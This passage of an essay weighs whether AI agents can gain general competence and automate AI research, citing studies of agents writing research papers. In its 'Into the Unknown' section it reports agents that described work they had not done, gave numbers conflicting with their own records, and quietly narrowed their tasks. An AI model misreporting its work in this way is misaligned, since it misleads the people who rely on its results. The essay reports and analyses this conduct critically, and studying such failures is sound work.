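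His objection is stronger for tasks that nobody can simulate or grade. He cites evidence that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass automatic grading, and code is much easier to judge than a business decision. Whether customers will want a new product depends on preferences they may not form until they see it. A simulator can't contain that information, however intelligent its designer is.

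Such results also take time, and running more agents at once doesn't shorten the wait. If it takes three years to see whether a company's strategy worked, a thousand agents advising a thousand companies would produce a thousand results, but only after three years, and a second generation that learned from the first would need three more. Reed concludes that AI systems will become good at most work only through use in the real economy. His argument implies a limit on how fast training data can expand, but doesn't settle how far it can eventually expand.

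### Patches or general competence

Besides filling individual gaps, training on many tasks might produce the general competence that those tasks were meant to replace. The CoinRun agents acquired a general skill once they practised on enough different levels. But such a skill extends only as far as the training varies, so agents still ran past a coin that someone had moved, and KataGo still lost to new kinds of ring after training on many others.

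One could find out which is happening in language models by tracking how many examples each new task requires. The thousandth task should need far fewer than the tenth if the models are becoming generally competent, and about as many if they learn each task separately. Patel points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from experts and will soon spend tens of billions. That suggests the number of examples per task isn't falling quickly, but total spending can also rise because companies add more tasks or harder ones.

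Patel sees a contradiction in this spending. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, there is no point in teaching them to use spreadsheets beforehand, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. He admits that teaching a common skill once might be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. The spending is therefore weak evidence about what the companies expect.

Patel also takes the speed at which competitors catch up as evidence that data drives most progress. Open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A competitor can collect data by questioning a public model, but can't copy its training methods that way. However, Patel suggested in 2025 that poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering might keep the leading companies level, and these would spread training methods as well as data.

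Some sceptics hold that current models only recombine a vast stock of data. People in a new situation can notice that it is new, see which features matter, and keep the goal in mind while working out what to do, and these sceptics think models lack those abilities. They argue that engineers can fix almost any failure once they have turned it into a test, but that models will fail again on the next unfamiliar case because the underlying ability is still missing. Optimists see these failures and repairs as steady progress towards systems that are good enough. Deciding between these views requires tasks that nobody could have put into the training data.

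### Success on unsolved problems

Models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen, because they have now solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. GPT-6 Astra proved or disproved several of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. This report is second-hand, and it leaves unclear how much of the proof was Claude's idea.

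These results rule out simple copying, but not recombination of training data. They also come from mathematics, which suits the coverage argument well because Lean can check any number of attempted proofs, so a model can practise as AlphaZero did.

Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving the problem after more than 800 combined hours of work. People had chosen the problem, and the agents had a score to improve, which measured how well the stronger model performed.

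### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer because it wasn't public, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

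They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that the distribution of its data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credit for experiments.

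The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

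The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned those ideas too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, never changed direction in the remaining 110, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called its argument a "proof by example". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

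The agents had access to automatic reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have designed better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable automatic reviewer could provide the feedback needed to train research judgment with reinforcement learning. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognise good work or just reject everything.

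Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the second question had most of the same problems. It used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

This is roughly what Reed's argument predicts. Code runs or crashes at once, and the internet has many examples of how to fix it. A researcher may need months to learn that an experiment was too small or that she should have started again, and hardly anyone publishes a record of such decisions. But the study covers only two questions. No human researcher tried to answer them in six days for comparison, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

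A larger study followed in October. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas for following up earlier papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents received these conditions in advance, and each attempted all 15 follow-ups with no time limit.

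None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that conflicted with its own records. Of the 21 that passed, 11 were by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. Lee and colleagues also found that agents were too lenient in checking their own work, rarely went back to try another approach, and reduced the scope of the task without saying so. The first two weaknesses also appeared in the NeurIPS experiment, but the dishonesty did not, perhaps because the main agent there had instructions to double-check its helpers' results. It caught five results that were invented or misreported.

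The count of zero is less damning than it sounds, because a paper had to satisfy every counted criterion at each of three stages (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026). If there were 50 independent criteria and a paper had a 98% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only 36% of the time. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, so it graded its own papers along with its competitors'. The high rate of false claims is harder to discount, because strict grading cannot make a true number contradict the records.

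### Automating the search for a better way to learn

Patel's June essay ends with the companies' plan for jobs that training data can't cover. They intend to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. In 2025, he had called this idea "super implausible". People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and the automated researchers would have to solve it without the basic learning abilities of a child.

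By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by the progress in subjects where a computer can check the answer. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published later that month, he still argued, as before, that models are less productive at work because they lack some learning abilities.

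An inventor doesn't need the ability she is trying to build, so the plan isn't circular. AlphaZero's developers could not play Go nearly as well as their program. Through extremely wasteful trial and error, evolution produced brains that learn from little experience. The plan's success depends on whether finding a better learning method is the kind of problem that today's agents are good at.

Learning more from a fixed amount of text is partly that kind of problem, because agents could try thousands of ideas and score each one automatically, as people have done on a smaller scale. But gains in small experiments may not carry over to large models, and predicting text is not the same as learning a new job. Reed argues that researchers confined to a data centre would need a varied set of real problems to tell which of two learning methods was better. Choosing those problems, and noticing when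 the score has become misleading, takes the judgment that agents lacked in both studies of open-ended research.

Automated research could also help by reducing C, even without finding a better learning method. If an agent could collect a few hundred labelled slides and train a small model on them for $50, the laboratory's macrophage task would be well worth automating. In Chollet's terms, the learning system would then include the agent that arranges the training, and this larger system could acquire new skills cheaply, though it would still need the biologist to label the slides.

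The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) quotes METR's main finding, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics objected that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on computing had grown even faster than its models' capabilities. The finding also concerns well-specified tasks, where the coverage argument is strongest, so it provides little evidence about research judgment.

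In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the effect of AI on its own progress would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, this means that each improvement leads to another a tenth to a fifth as large, so all the improvements together add up to only 1.11 to 1.25 times the first. This is an argument against runaway growth, but it doesn't rule out automated researchers finding a better learning method, since one good discovery would be enough.

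### What would settle it

The case for automated research would be much stronger if researchers with unpublished papers began to accept agents' answers to their questions, especially in fields where the agents had little practice. It would be stronger still if agents found a learning method that cut the data a large model needs by a factor of 100 and also worked on tasks not used to develop it. The spread of on-the-job learning would also strengthen the case if an agent could learn a laboratory's way of preparing slides from one explanation and remember it the following week.

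The argument would be weaker if scores on well-specified tasks kept doubling while experts kept rejecting open-ended work for the same reasons, or if the cost of adding each new skill stayed the same. If companies still had to hire hundreds of experts for each new skill after several years of automated research, the automated researchers would evidently not have solved the problem they were built to solve.

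In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil thinks full automation will most likely take until about 2040. Yet Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027. This would test generalization only if the games were released after the model's training ended.
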